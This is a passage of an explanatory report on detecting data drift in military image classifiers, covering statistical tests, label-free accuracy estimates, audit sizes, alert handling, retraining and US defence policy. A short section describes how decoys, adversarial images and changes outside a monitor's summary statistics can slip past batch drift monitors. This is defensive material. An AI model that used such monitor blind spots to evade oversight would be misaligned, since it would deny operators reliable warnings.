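A drift test can easily miss a few decoys in a large batch. Replacing five images in 1,000 with decoys changes any running total by at most 0.005, while the 5% cut-off for comparing a batch of 1,000 with 10,000 reference images is 0.045. Overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point. But if the batch also contains ten real launchers and the classifier labels all 15 objects "launcher", a third of the launchers it reports are decoys. Developers should therefore set an acceptable loss for each important class as well as for the whole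 batch.

Scoring images one at a time avoids this dilution, but a convincing decoy looks like the real launchers in the training data, so there is no reason to expect its OOD score to be high.

### Deliberate deception

Armies have long used camouflage and dummy vehicles to mislead human observers. An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier give a wrong label. A batch monitor does not protect against any of these forms of deception.

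The drift test's false-alarm limit describes how often ordinary sampling variation would cross the threshold. It doesn't give the probability of detecting deception, because an opponent doesn't choose images at random. Deception may also affect only a few targets, each a small part of an image, and the classifier will have labelled them before the batch is complete.

Every monitor also discards information when it reduces an image to a few numbers. Badea and colleagues reduced each embedding to 64 numbers before comparing batches. When they changed the embeddings only in ways that these 64 numbers don't capture, the monitor raised no alert in six tests. They designed the change to be harmless, but the monitor could miss a harmful change for the same reason.

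An opponent could also exploit alerts by making widespread changes that don't make the classifier less accurate. These might set off so many alerts that operators start to ignore the monitor, or stop using a classifier that still works. Developers can measure the classifier's vulnerability to deception more directly by testing it on images of camouflaged and dummy vehicles before it enters service, though an opponent may then try something they didn't test.

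### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest way to estimate the classifier's accuracy on new images is to use its average confidence on them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this on FMoW-WILDS, a public collection of satellite images, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). The estimate differed from the true accuracy by 33.5 percentage points on average. Recalibrating the classifier on held-out images from the original source reduced the error to 12.8 points, which is larger than the loss in the off-nadir example.

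Uncertainty monitoring raises an alert when the classifier's predictions become less certain, without estimating accuracy. DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty* demonstrates this with YOLOv8, a public object detector. The software calculates the entropy of each detection's class scores, which is higher when the prediction is less certain. It then measures the distance between the new entropies and the reference entropies, and divides this by the distance between two sets of familiar images. The ratio was 0.20 for 200 held-out everyday photographs and 3.43 for 200 drone images of open water, and only the drone images triggered an alert.

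The demonstration doesn't measure the detector's accuracy on the drone images, so it can't show that the alert meant more errors. The software drops detections with very low scores, and an object that the detector misses entirely adds nothing to the entropies. The drone images produced 5,613 detections, half as many as the everyday photographs did. The detector may have missed objects, or the scenes may have contained fewer of them, and it's impossible to tell which from the entropies.

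Garg and colleagues propose a better estimate, average thresholded confidence, which works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on held-out images with known labels, and record its accuracy and its confidence in each label.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of images with higher confidence equals the accuracy. If the classifier is right on 890 of 1,000 images, 890 must score above the threshold.
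3. Count how many new images score above the same threshold. If 810 of 1,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 81%.

The method requires only that the number of images above the threshold, 810, match the number that the classifier gets right. They need not be the same images.

On the satellite images, this estimate was wrong by an average of about 2.7 percentage points, so it could probably have revealed an eight-point loss in accuracy. In four tests on everyday images, the classes were familiar but included kinds of animal or object missing from training, and the average error rose to between 6.6 and 18.3 points, depending on the collection. A new type of tank within the class "tank" is a similar problem, so the method is likely to be least reliable when an army introduces new equipment.

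Developers could instead use labelled examples of earlier shifts to learn how a drift measure relates to accuracy. Garg and colleagues did this with a measure based on the change in average confidence. Fitting it to shifts in familiar kinds of animal reduced the average error of its accuracy estimates for unfamiliar kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 percentage points. Thresholded confidence had an average error of 10.2 points without any such fitting.

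### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images in every situation. Even if we knew everything about the training data and the new, unlabelled images, we could be certain of the accuracy only by making a further assumption that determines the correct labels.

For example, suppose that developers test a classifier on equal numbers of launcher tiles and other tiles, and it correctly labels 90% of the launchers and 98% of the rest. In service, it labels 288 of 10,000 tiles "launcher". For simplicity, assume that tiles with the same label look alike. Two explanations fit these numbers.

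| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The look of each class | The right label for each image |
| Launchers in the 10,000 tiles | 100 | About 1,180 |
| Launchers that the classifier misses | 10 | About 900 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.9% | 90.9% |

Under label shift, launchers have become rare, and the classifier still finds 90% of them. Under covariate shift, each of its labels is as reliable as it was in testing. About 9% of the tiles it labelled "other" in testing were launchers, so about 900 of the 9,712 tiles it labelled "other" in service would be launchers too. The images and the classifier's outputs are identical in both cases, so more unlabelled images wouldn't show which shift had occurred.

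Thresholded confidence assumes that the relationship between confidence and accuracy stays roughly the same, and confident errors violate that assumption. Suppose a classifier gives every label about 90% confidence but is right only 25% of the time, as Simpson's target recogniser may have done. If the threshold is 0.80, nearly every image scores above it, and the method estimates an accuracy close to 100%. An uncertainty monitor would also raise no alert if confidence was just as high on the reference images. Lehmann and colleagues found that most models became more overconfident as cloud thickened, so this failure is realistic for overhead images.

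Some researchers have built detectors specifically for harmful shift. As Badea and colleagues describe it, a method by Amoukou and colleagues trains a second model to predict the classifier's errors. The method uses labelled images to decide which of these predictions count as "high error", then tracks the share of images with such predictions over time while limiting false alarms. Badea and colleagues tried part of the method on their X-rays, and it predicted harm poorly. They point out that their error model explained at most 8% of the variation in errors, so this wasn't a fair test. The method also assumes that new errors will resemble old ones, because the second model learns from errors made under old conditions. If a new vehicle variant leads the classifier to make confident mistakes unlike any in the second model's training data, the second model may predict that the classifier is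 right.

### Tracking errors with a trickle of labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid these assumptions by using true labels, which may arrive late and for only some of the images. Their monitor works in three steps.

1. Before deployment, measure the error rate on held-out images and calculate U, an upper limit on the true rate.
2. As labels arrive from service, keep updating L, a lower limit on the error rate there.
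3. Raise an alert when L > U + ε.

L comes from a confidence sequence, a series of limits that, unlike ordinary confidence limits, remain valid however often someone checks them. If the rise in errors stays within ε, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alert is below a level that the developers choose, such as 5%. This holds for covariate shift, label shift, concept drift and mixtures of them, as long as the labelled images are representative of the rest.

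When conditions change gradually, the monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long good period can hide a recent loss of accuracy. If the first 900 labels show 10% errors and the next 100 show 50%, the average is only 14%. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alert when any test crosses its limit. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents a method that also looks for the point of change, and shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when errors rise more.

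The safety margins can make the monitor slow to detect a real rise in errors. In the off-nadir example, the error rate rises from 11% to 19%. With 1,000 held-out images, U is about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate, or 13.5%. If users accept a rise of five points, L must exceed 18.5%, and the true rate is only half a point higher. Even a single test at a fixed time would need more than 50,000 labels to detect that difference 90% of the time, and continuous monitoring would need more. With 10,000 held-out images, U is only about 0.8 points above the measured rate, and the single test needs about 2,600 labels. Labeling more images before deployment can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed in service.

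*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the same comparison of error rates and also limits false alarms. Prediction-powered methods in general combine a model's predictions with a small number of true labels, which they use to correct bias in the predictions. The more accurate the predictions, the more labels this saves.

### How many labels does an audit need?

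A one-off audit only tests whether accuracy on one batch is lower than before. The table gives the number of independent labelled images needed for a 90% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The calculation ignores any uncertainty in the original 89% accuracy.

| Accuracy falls from 89% to | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 60 |
| 81% | 160 |
| 84% | 390 |
| 87% | 2,240 |

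An audit of a few hundred images is therefore large enough to detect a serious loss of accuracy but far too small to detect a slight one. Auditors need more labels when several images come from the same pass, because those images tend to share errors. If they take ten images from each pass and the correlation between errors within a pass is 0.1, they need about 300 labels instead of 160.

Auditors must choose the images at random from the new batch. Kore and colleagues warn that an audit can miss a loss of accuracy if it samples patients in the old mix after the real mix has changed. In the off-nadir example, auditors who still took 70% of their sample from angles below 20 degrees would measure an accuracy of 89%, although the true figure was 81%. A drift alert is therefore useful even when labels are available, because it shows auditors when to change the sample.

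Rare targets need a different sample. If 1% of tiles show a launcher, 160 random tiles will contain only one or two, too few to measure how many the classifier misses. Sampling the tiles it labelled "launcher" separately from the others works better. In the example with two explanations, checking ten of the 288 tiles labelled "launcher" would usually show which explanation is right, because about three would be real under label shift and nearly all ten under covariate shift. Checking 50 of the other 9,712 tiles would find at least one missed launcher 99% of the time if there were 900 among them, but only 5% of the time if there were ten.

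These figures are reliable only if the auditors' labels are right. An analyst who works from the same image as the classifier may be fooled by the same decoy, and the audit would then count a false detection as correct. Labels from another sensor or from people on the ground take longer to obtain, but they can reveal errors that are not visible in the image.

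## What should operators and developers do after an alert?

A labelled audit can take days or weeks, and the classifier keeps labelling images in the meantime. Before anyone decides what to do with the classifier's labels, a technician or developer should find out what caused the alert. A broken sensor, a wrong time stamp and an unfamiliar viewing angle can all trigger the same alert, but they need different responses.

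### Finding the cause

| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata error | A field has changed but the pixels haven't, or the two contradict each other | Correct the field and repeat the comparison |
| Sensor fault | The pixels have changed on one sensor, under the usual recorded conditions | Set that sensor's images aside and repair it |
| New mix of familiar conditions | Shares have changed, but few images lie outside the training range | Recalculate expected accuracy from old test results |
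| Conditions absent from training | Many images lie outside the training range or far from any training image | Stop relying on the classifier for those images and label a sample |

It makes sense to check the metadata first, because an error there can look like the other causes. If a supplier starts recording viewing angles from the horizontal instead of the vertical, views at 20 degrees off-nadir appear as 70, far outside the training range, although the pixels and embeddings look the same as before. Correcting the field solves the problem unless other software has already used the wrong value. For example, if a pipeline resamples every image to 0.50 m per pixel and the metadata list 0.50 m images as 1.0 m, a tank that should span 14 pixels reaches the classifier at 28.

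A sensor fault usually affects one sensor, while others over the same region look normal. If images from every sensor darkened in the same week, the weather or season is a more likely cause. Developers shouldn't add faulty images to the training set, because the classifier would adapt to a condition that ends when engineers repair the sensor. DataEval recommends excluding a collection event if it has a known calibration error, but collecting more images if the unusual condition is a real part of operations.

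Developers can use the range check and the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images to tell a new mix of familiar conditions from conditions absent from training. They can use DataEval's divergence score to judge urgency. If the drift test is significant but the score is near 0, the shift is small enough to record and keep watching. A score near 1 means that old test results probably no longer predict accuracy.

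Some OOD methods show which pixels in an image are unusual. According to DataEval, a change in the target, such as a new vehicle type, usually affects the model more than a change in the background.

Several causes can occur together. A new satellite, for example, may take images at a steeper angle and save them in a different file format. If the cause remains unclear, it is safer to assume that the training data did not include the new conditions. This assumption may waste analysts' time, but it avoids leaving operators with untested labels.

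### What a warning should contain

Suppose 80 images in a batch of 200 have off-nadir angles between 45 and 55 degrees, while the training images stop at 40. A useful warning would read: "80 images have off-nadir angles of 45–55°, above the training limit of 40°. Accuracy at these angles is unknown. On images like the other 120, the classifier was about 85% correct in tests." The operator learns which condition changed, by how much, and what is known about accuracy under it, none of which appears in a warning such as "Drift detected, p < 0.001."

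The software should also mark the 80 images individually. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports online experiments in which people adjusted an algorithm's numerical predictions. Participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unusual cases made adjustments that were too similar for the two kinds. Their answers were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind. Warnings on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35%, endorsements of familiar cases by 28%, and both together by 49%. The participants weren't image analysts, but operators who get only a batch-wide warning also have to tell familiar cases from unusual ones themselves.

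Any label that endorses a classification must be based on test results. An image that triggers no drift warning may still show a decoy or a new vehicle variant, so "similar to tested images" is a more accurate label than "reliable".

Explanations of the classifier's reasoning may not help much. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) found that interactive explanations made people rate the AI's help as more useful, but improved their decisions only to a limited extent and may have reinforced their biases.

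### Do warnings change how far people rely on automated recognition?

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested a message close to a drift warning on 236 West Point cadets. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shapes of their wings and tails and had 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested under these conditions or as still being tested.

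Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was not. In a comparison group of 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, the rates were nearly the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI system or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues report the cadets' overall switching rate as 14% in one table and 6.5% in the text, so the contrast between the two descriptions is safer to use than the exact rates.

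The experiment shows that a short statement about testing can reduce officer cadets' reliance on advice, but not that their decisions improved, because the correctness of the advice didn't depend on the description. The cadets also got 77% of practice answers right, against 52% for the comparison group, so they may have needed less advice.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people from a Canadian university searched sonar images for naval mines. For two blocks of 100 images, an automated recogniser drew a box around each suspected mine, using different settings for each block.

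| Setting | False alarms on images without a mine | Mines missed | Images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm | 12% | 22% | 83% |
| High false-alarm | 24% | 10% | 83% |

Only some participants learned which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect. Those who weren't told reported mines more readily under the high setting, although mines were equally common in both blocks. The informed group's readiness to report a mine hardly changed. They trusted the recogniser more, but weren't significantly better at telling mines from other objects. Across both groups, participants judged 81–82% of images correctly with the recogniser and 84% without it late in the session.

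A warning can therefore change how people use a classifier without making them better at the task. None of these experiments gave trained image analysts a real drift alert, so we don't know how large the effect would be in deployment.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Knocton and colleagues cite earlier work in which people complied with alerts less when a smaller share of the alerts were correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, was 79% for their own recogniser at the high setting, because half of the images contained a mine. If only 1% did, it would be about 4%, for the same reason that most "launcher" labels were false where launchers were rare.

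The participants didn't show the cry-wolf effect, since the uninformed group followed the recogniser's tendency to report mines on its high setting. But participants saw only 200 images with the recogniser and never learned which alarms were false, so the effect had little chance to develop.

A drift monitor that tests daily at the 5% level raises about 18 false alarms a year. If it also detects two harmful shifts, only 2 of its 20 alerts call for action. Setting the alert threshold to allow one false alarm a year improves that to 2 of 3, provided the monitor still detects both shifts. Real but harmless shifts, such as changes of season, can undo much of this gain. If ten of them also trigger alerts, only 2 of 13 alerts call for action.

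Technicians should receive every alert, and operators only those that affect how they should use the classifier. DataEval's tutorial suggests reducing false alarms by taking a majority vote among several detectors. The vote helps less if all the detectors use the same embeddings, because one odd batch can then cause false alarms in several of them at once.

### Withholding, filtering or sending images to analysts

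Withholding labels prevents operators from acting on wrong ones, but somebody still has to look at the images. Analysts who normally open only the images in which a classifier has found something would never see the unlabeled ones. Kahn and colleagues describe a related form of over-reliance, the error of omission, in which people fail to act because the automation gave no alert. The software should therefore move images with withheld labels into an analyst's queue and show that no classification is available, because an empty result could look like "no target found".

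Raising the confidence threshold means showing only labels above a higher score. This can remove false detections, but it can't recover missed targets and usually causes more of them. It would have been the wrong response for the solar-panel classifier, whose errors on IGN images were mostly missed panels. It also fails if the classifier is confidently wrong, as many models were under synthetic cloud. Operators should use it only after labelled images from the new conditions have shown that high-scoring labels are still reliable.

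If there are enough analysts, having them review images is the most dependable option. At three minutes per image, the 80 steep views would take four hours. Simulations in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) suggest that it helps to choose those images partly by how unfamiliar they are, since a method that did so outperformed other ways of dividing the work when the shift was severe. In one test, the software learned from handwritten digits and then received photographs of house numbers, which are about as easy for people to read. Analysts may not do as well with cloudy or steep images, which are harder for people too.

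Analysts are a weaker safeguard when they are tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats with automatic cues. The cues didn't improve performance over unaided work at times of day when participants were most alert. Participants became more confident in their false alarms when they were fatigued. On night shifts, it may be worth having a second analyst check priority images from an unfamiliar condition.

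### Should an alert trigger retraining?

DataEval's tutorial states that developers should retrain a model if they detect drift, although its conclusion only suggests considering it. DataEval's guide to results instead calls drift "a signal to investigate" before retraining. Investigating first is the better default because an alert can come from a metadata error, a sensor fault or a harmless change. Retraining is appropriate for an alert that has passed triage if the new condition is likely to last, the training data don't cover it, and labelled images are available. If an audit has also found lower accuracy, there is little reason to delay retraining.

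Checking performance before retraining can avoid unnecessary work. While choosing datasets for an experiment, Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found that 190 of 428 recorded features in a civilian card-fraud dataset had shifted between the earlier and later halves, but performance on the later half hadn't fallen consistently. An input monitor would have raised a strong alert, even though there would have been little for retraining to fix.

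*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the usual practice of retraining after every detected shift ignores the cost of retraining. The right time to retrain depends on that cost, how harmful mistakes are and how the model will perform in future. For example, if retraining would recover six percentage points of accuracy on 3,000 images a month, it would prevent 180 errors a month. Over a six-month deployment, it would prevent 1,080 errors, or 720 if the new model took two months to arrive. Developers can weigh the errors prevented against the labelling, testing and approval that a new model requires.

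### Drift, schedule or measured error

Dasari simulated three rules for deciding when to retrain and compared them with a model that never retrained. The first rule retrained on a fixed schedule, the second when the average error over recent cases passed a limit, and the third when a statistical detector called ADWIN found a change in the errors. Each rule was limited to 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the drift began halfway through the simulation. The table gives accuracy on artificial data after the drift began, for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

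| Rule | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error limit used most of its budget responding to random noise before the drift began, while ADWIN used only 30% of its budget under gradual drift. The schedule always had about half its budget left when the drift began, but this advantage was partly due to the experiment's timing. The error limit did better when conditions alternated, but that difference could be due to chance.

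Dasari used a simple linear model, mostly on tables of numbers, and gave it the correct label after every prediction. Military developers rarely get labels that quickly. The experiment also didn't test retraining in response to a change in the inputs, because ADWIN monitored the model's errors.

Other civilian evidence is more favourable to reactive rules. In a synthetic test in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes Amazon's own monitoring product, retraining triggered by measured error achieved lower error than the same number of retrainings at regular intervals. One likely reason the results differ is that some rules mistook more noise for real change than others did. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a study of models that forecast demand for computing capacity, drift-triggered retraining was usually about as accurate as monthly retraining and sometimes more accurate,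 but in one case monthly retraining was significantly better.

It is reasonable to review an image classifier regularly, and to retrain it before the next review if triage and a labelled audit support doing so. Dasari mentions a similar combination but didn't test it. The interval between reviews must be longer than the time needed to produce a new model. In the simulations, when retraining took 520 steps on a 500-step schedule, it blocked every second scheduled retraining. Similarly, if labelling, training and approval take seven months, a six-monthly schedule delivers one new model a year.

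Dasari also updated the model slightly after every labelled case, and the choice of rule then made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. Few military users could adopt this method, because it needs a steady supply of labels and produces a model that changes faster than anyone can test it.

### Choosing which images to label

Analysts can label only a small share of the new images. DataEval's Prioritize tool ranks unlabelled images by their average distance from the nearest labelled ones in embedding space. For new data, DataEval's guidance is to start with the most distant images, which should add the most information to the training set.

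Corrupted frames will also rank high, so developers should remove them first. Near-duplicates are common too, because satellites and drones photograph the same ground repeatedly. Labelling eight images from each of ten passes will usually improve a classifier more than labelling 40 from each of two.

Developers could spend part of the labelling budget on the most distant images and the rest on images from across the whole range of distances, because the most unusual images aren't always the best ones to train on. In DataEval's tests of ways to pick a subset of a dataset, drawing evenly from the whole range of scores improved models most consistently, while choosing the hardest images first didn't reliably beat random selection. An accuracy audit still needs a separate random sample.

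DataEval can also estimate how many labels are enough by fitting a curve to the model's results with different amounts of training data. Written for the error rate with n labelled images, the curve is

error = c × n^(−m) + c₀

The constant c₀ is the error that remains however many images developers add. With c = 3, m = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.10, the error is 40% with 100 images, 25% with 400 and 15% with 3,600, and it never falls below 10%. If users need an error of 5%, they need a different sensor, a different model or an easier task. Steep views of Atlanta may have such a limit, because even a model trained on them did badly.

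### Retraining without losing earlier skills

Developers can train a new model from scratch or fine-tune the existing one by continuing its training on additional images. They must also decide how much old data to include. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes a sliding window, which keeps only the newest data, from full-history retraining, which keeps everything. A sliding window takes less computation, but the model may become less accurate on conditions that appear only in older data, a problem called forgetting.

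Dasari found that scheduled retraining slightly reduced accuracy on loan records. A model that learned continuously was 71.5% accurate without full retraining and 70.2% accurate when it was also retrained on a schedule using a small set of recent loans. Dasari attributes the difference to a temporary loss of knowledge after each retraining.

The loss could be much larger with images. The Atlanta model trained only on steep views did poorly on near-overhead views. The model trained on all angles avoided that loss, and its F1 on the steepest views was only 0.05 lower than the steep-only model's. Weir and colleagues trained these models separately, so the comparison doesn't measure forgetting during fine-tuning, but it supports keeping a broad selection of old images in the training set.

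Before releasing a new model, developers should test it and the old one on the same images, taken from both the old and the new conditions. These images should come from whole passes kept out of training, because tiles from one pass are so alike that a model trained on some of them can score well on the rest without having learned to handle the condition in general. Developers should also compare the results for each type of view separately, since a large gain on steep views could hide a loss on overhead ones in the overall average.

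Testing the old and new models on the same images makes a small loss easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 independent images from the old conditions, 40 are classified correctly only by the old model and 20 only by the new one. The new model is then two percentage points less accurate. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The two accuracy figures would be much weaker evidence without a record of which images each model got wrong.

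### Updating the reference set

Once the new model is in service, the monitor needs a reference set that matches it. With the old set, every batch of steep views will trigger an alert even though the new model can handle them. Developers should add held-out images of the new condition to the reference set, recompute any embeddings with the new model, and set the alert limits again.

Operators and developers should add a condition to the reference set only if the new model has passed its tests under that condition. If the model still labels just 60% of images correctly at viewing angles above 45 degrees, adding those images to the reference set would stop the alert without fixing the errors. According to DataEval, updating the reference set after a lasting shift involves new data, labelling and model qualification, so it shouldn't happen automatically whenever recent images look different.

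Frequent updates can also hide slow drift, just as comparing each batch only with the previous month's images does. Developers should therefore keep the original reference set as well. DataEval recommends recording divergence scores over time, since a gradual rise may never trigger a test on a single batch. Developers should compute all of these scores with the same embedding network, because a change of network could look like a change in the images.

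Accuracy can slip in the same gradual way. If developers compare each model only with the previous one and tolerate a loss of two percentage points each time, five updates can lower accuracy by ten points without any model failing a test. Developers can prevent this by testing every new model against the original accuracy requirement, on a test set that includes the original images. They should also store each model with its own reference set and alert limits, so that operators who have to return to an earlier model can monitor it correctly.

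## What do armed forces require, and what have they put into use?

The US Department of Defense requires the organisations that test its AI-enabled systems to make timely detection of data drift possible, but it does not prescribe a method or an alert threshold. Its AI office has paid for software that can detect drift, and the US Navy has tried faster retraining in an exercise with underwater drones. The public documents describe what programmes must plan in much more detail than how well any monitor has worked. Britain and NATO have their own policies on military AI, which may impose different duties.

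### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires the service or agency that owns such a weapon to provide for monitoring that identifies changes in the system's design or operating environment that call for more testing. The aim is to prevent the weapon from striking people or objects that commanders didn't intend to hit, and to prevent outsiders from interfering with it. A new region or season changes the operating environment, so monitoring the classifier's inputs is one way to comply. But the directive doesn't mention drift, and a programme could presumably comply through periodic expert review.

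A later passage comes closer to drift monitoring, which compares data inputs. It requires three senior officials to verify, before certain autonomous weapons enter service, that a monitoring regime covers "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could contribute to failures.

Few image classifiers need this check. The directive requires it for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, but exempts some of these, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, are also exempt, although the general monitoring duty still covers them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the check in cases of urgent military need.

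The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a classifier that only sorts satellite images for analysts. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify potential targets and point them out to operators. It is therefore unclear whether the directive covers the image program at Fort Liberty, which proposed a target for a rocket launcher. The directive requires the owner to monitor the program if it counts as part of the weapon, but not if it counts as a separate intelligence tool.

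*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that treating a kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right would require a new definition.

The directive also affects what developers can do after an alert. Tests must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data, and any changes made after the first operational tests must also be tested. An autonomous weapon that passed the senior review needs another one if its algorithms, environment or targets change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. Adding winter images of the same region and vehicles would probably stay within an approval that covered winter operations, but extending a desert vehicle recogniser to ships would probably require another review.

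### The 2024 test manual

The policy that names data drift is the Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.101, 2024). It took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers AI-enabled systems, including unarmed ones, that the department buys through its acquisition system. A reconnaissance classifier can therefore fall under the manual even if the weapons directive doesn't apply to it. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples.

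The manual's list of duties for test organisations includes a single line on drift: "Enable timely detection of data drift." Its glossary defines "data card" and "data poisoning" but not "data drift". The manual also doesn't specify what counts as timely, which quantities to compare, how many false alarms are acceptable or who should receive an alert. A programme that tests every batch and one that compares images once a quarter could therefore both claim to comply.

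The manual is more specific about the arrangements around a monitor.

| Who | Duty | Relevance to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Test planners | Write a monitoring plan for changes in design or environment that may require new tests | The plan can list the conditions to monitor |
| Programme manager | Set criteria that trigger testing and performance reports after fielding | A drift alert can be one of the criteria |
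| Test organisations | Support measures such as automated alerts, disengagement and a return to earlier versions | Someone must store the earlier models and their alert limits |

Planners must also identify which performance measures the programme will need to re-evaluate as new sensors, data and data feeds arrive. This requirement is sensible because the solar-panel classifier lost a lot of accuracy when only the image provider changed.

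Some of the checks the manual suggests make the same kind of comparison as a drift monitor, but they do so before deployment. Testers can measure how similar the test images are to the training images and how closely the test images match the expected operating environment. In the off-nadir example, a planner who expected 40% of views to exceed 30 degrees would find that such views made up only 10% of the training set. A test set drawn from the same source would have the same gap, and the developers could add more of these views to both sets before the first operational batch arrived.

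The manual also requires an independent test set that shares no images with the training data and that developers never see. The set must include familiar and out-of-distribution examples. Testers could use these images to measure a monitor's false-alarm and detection rates without relying on the developer's figures, though the manual doesn't call for this.

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), an information sheet from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), explains the reasoning behind such rules. Testing has to continue after fielding because it can't cover every operating condition and because both the systems and their surroundings keep changing. The sheet doesn't set detailed requirements.

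### Which rules are in force in late 2026?

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still treated Directive 3000.09 as current US policy. CSIS reports that on 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) argued for a limited revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No new version appears to have been made public by early October, so the 2023 text remains the best guide, but the update may not keep its monitoring clauses.

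Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as seeking to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned against a revision that shortens testing or weakens safeguards. If the Pentagon does shorten testing before fielding, monitoring afterwards will matter more, because classifiers will be used in more conditions that nobody tested. But a revision meant to speed up deployment could also weaken the monitoring requirement.

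In a January order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints on AI, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses. That framework could establish common drift checks, or it could assess each model only once.

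The 2024 manual is probably still in force, but the evidence is weak. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, a web page from the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), lists a manual on AI-enabled systems among the five that accompany the office's general test instruction. Such pages can stay online after a policy changes.

### DataEval and the JATIC test programme

The company ARiA develops DataEval as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a Pentagon programme that supplies software for testing AI models. For use after deployment, DataEval lists drift measures, limits on a model's likely performance under covariate shift, and guidance on which images to sample for measuring errors and retraining. The performance limits would come closest to what a commander wants to know, but they are valid only if the correct labels stay the same, so they do not cover new decoys or a change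 in the definition of a class.

JATIC tools exchange data in a common format called MAITE, where each item has an image, a label and metadata. According to DataEval's introductory page, the metadata must contain at least an identifier. A dataset can therefore meet the format with no record of sensor, time or viewing angle. To monitor collection conditions, a programme has to require those fields separately, preferably in the contract for the training data.

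Neither of these pages names a fielded system that uses DataEval. Its intended users are data scientists, developers and test engineers. The Pentagon's funding shows only that the department wanted the software developed. A unit could still be using it without a public announcement.

OpenTeams' *dataeval Shift Tutorial* shows how to run the drift checks in another test tool, checkmaite, which can turn the results into a slide deck. The example compares six everyday photographs with four others, which is enough to show that the software runs but not that it detects drift reliably.

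The tutorial warns that the tool's embeddings may be less meaningful for satellite images, greyscale images or unusual sensors, because the network that computes them was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary colour photographs. OpenTeams suggests DINOv2, a more general network, as a better default, but the tool doesn't yet support it. The standard check could miss drift in radar images because the network is insensitive to whatever changed. Before relying on a check that finds no drift, testers should confirm that the tool detects known shifts, such as a different radar or depression angle.

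### Project AMMO

In Project AMMO, the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, bought software from several suppliers to monitor and update the models that recognise targets for uncrewed underwater vehicles.

The first, Fiddler Labs, supplied the drift detection. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs* describes a "vector monitoring" feature for unstructured data, which includes images. The feature presumably compares embeddings, since embeddings are vectors. The software also groups similar images so developers can look for the cause of a problem. Fiddler demonstrated a prototype in secure government cloud systems. The Defense Innovation Unit claims the demonstration proved that the software could work across different platforms and sensors, but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

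Arize AI supplied a second set of tools for monitoring data and models. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, developers can use them to group images to find new kinds of target, then retrain the model quickly. The third company, Latent AI, compresses models to fit the small processors on vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* claims "minimal accuracy loss" from compression but gives no figure.

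Compression also changes the embeddings slightly, so developers should recompute the reference set with the compressed network, as they would after retraining. The 2024 manual separately tells testers to consider how compression affects a model.

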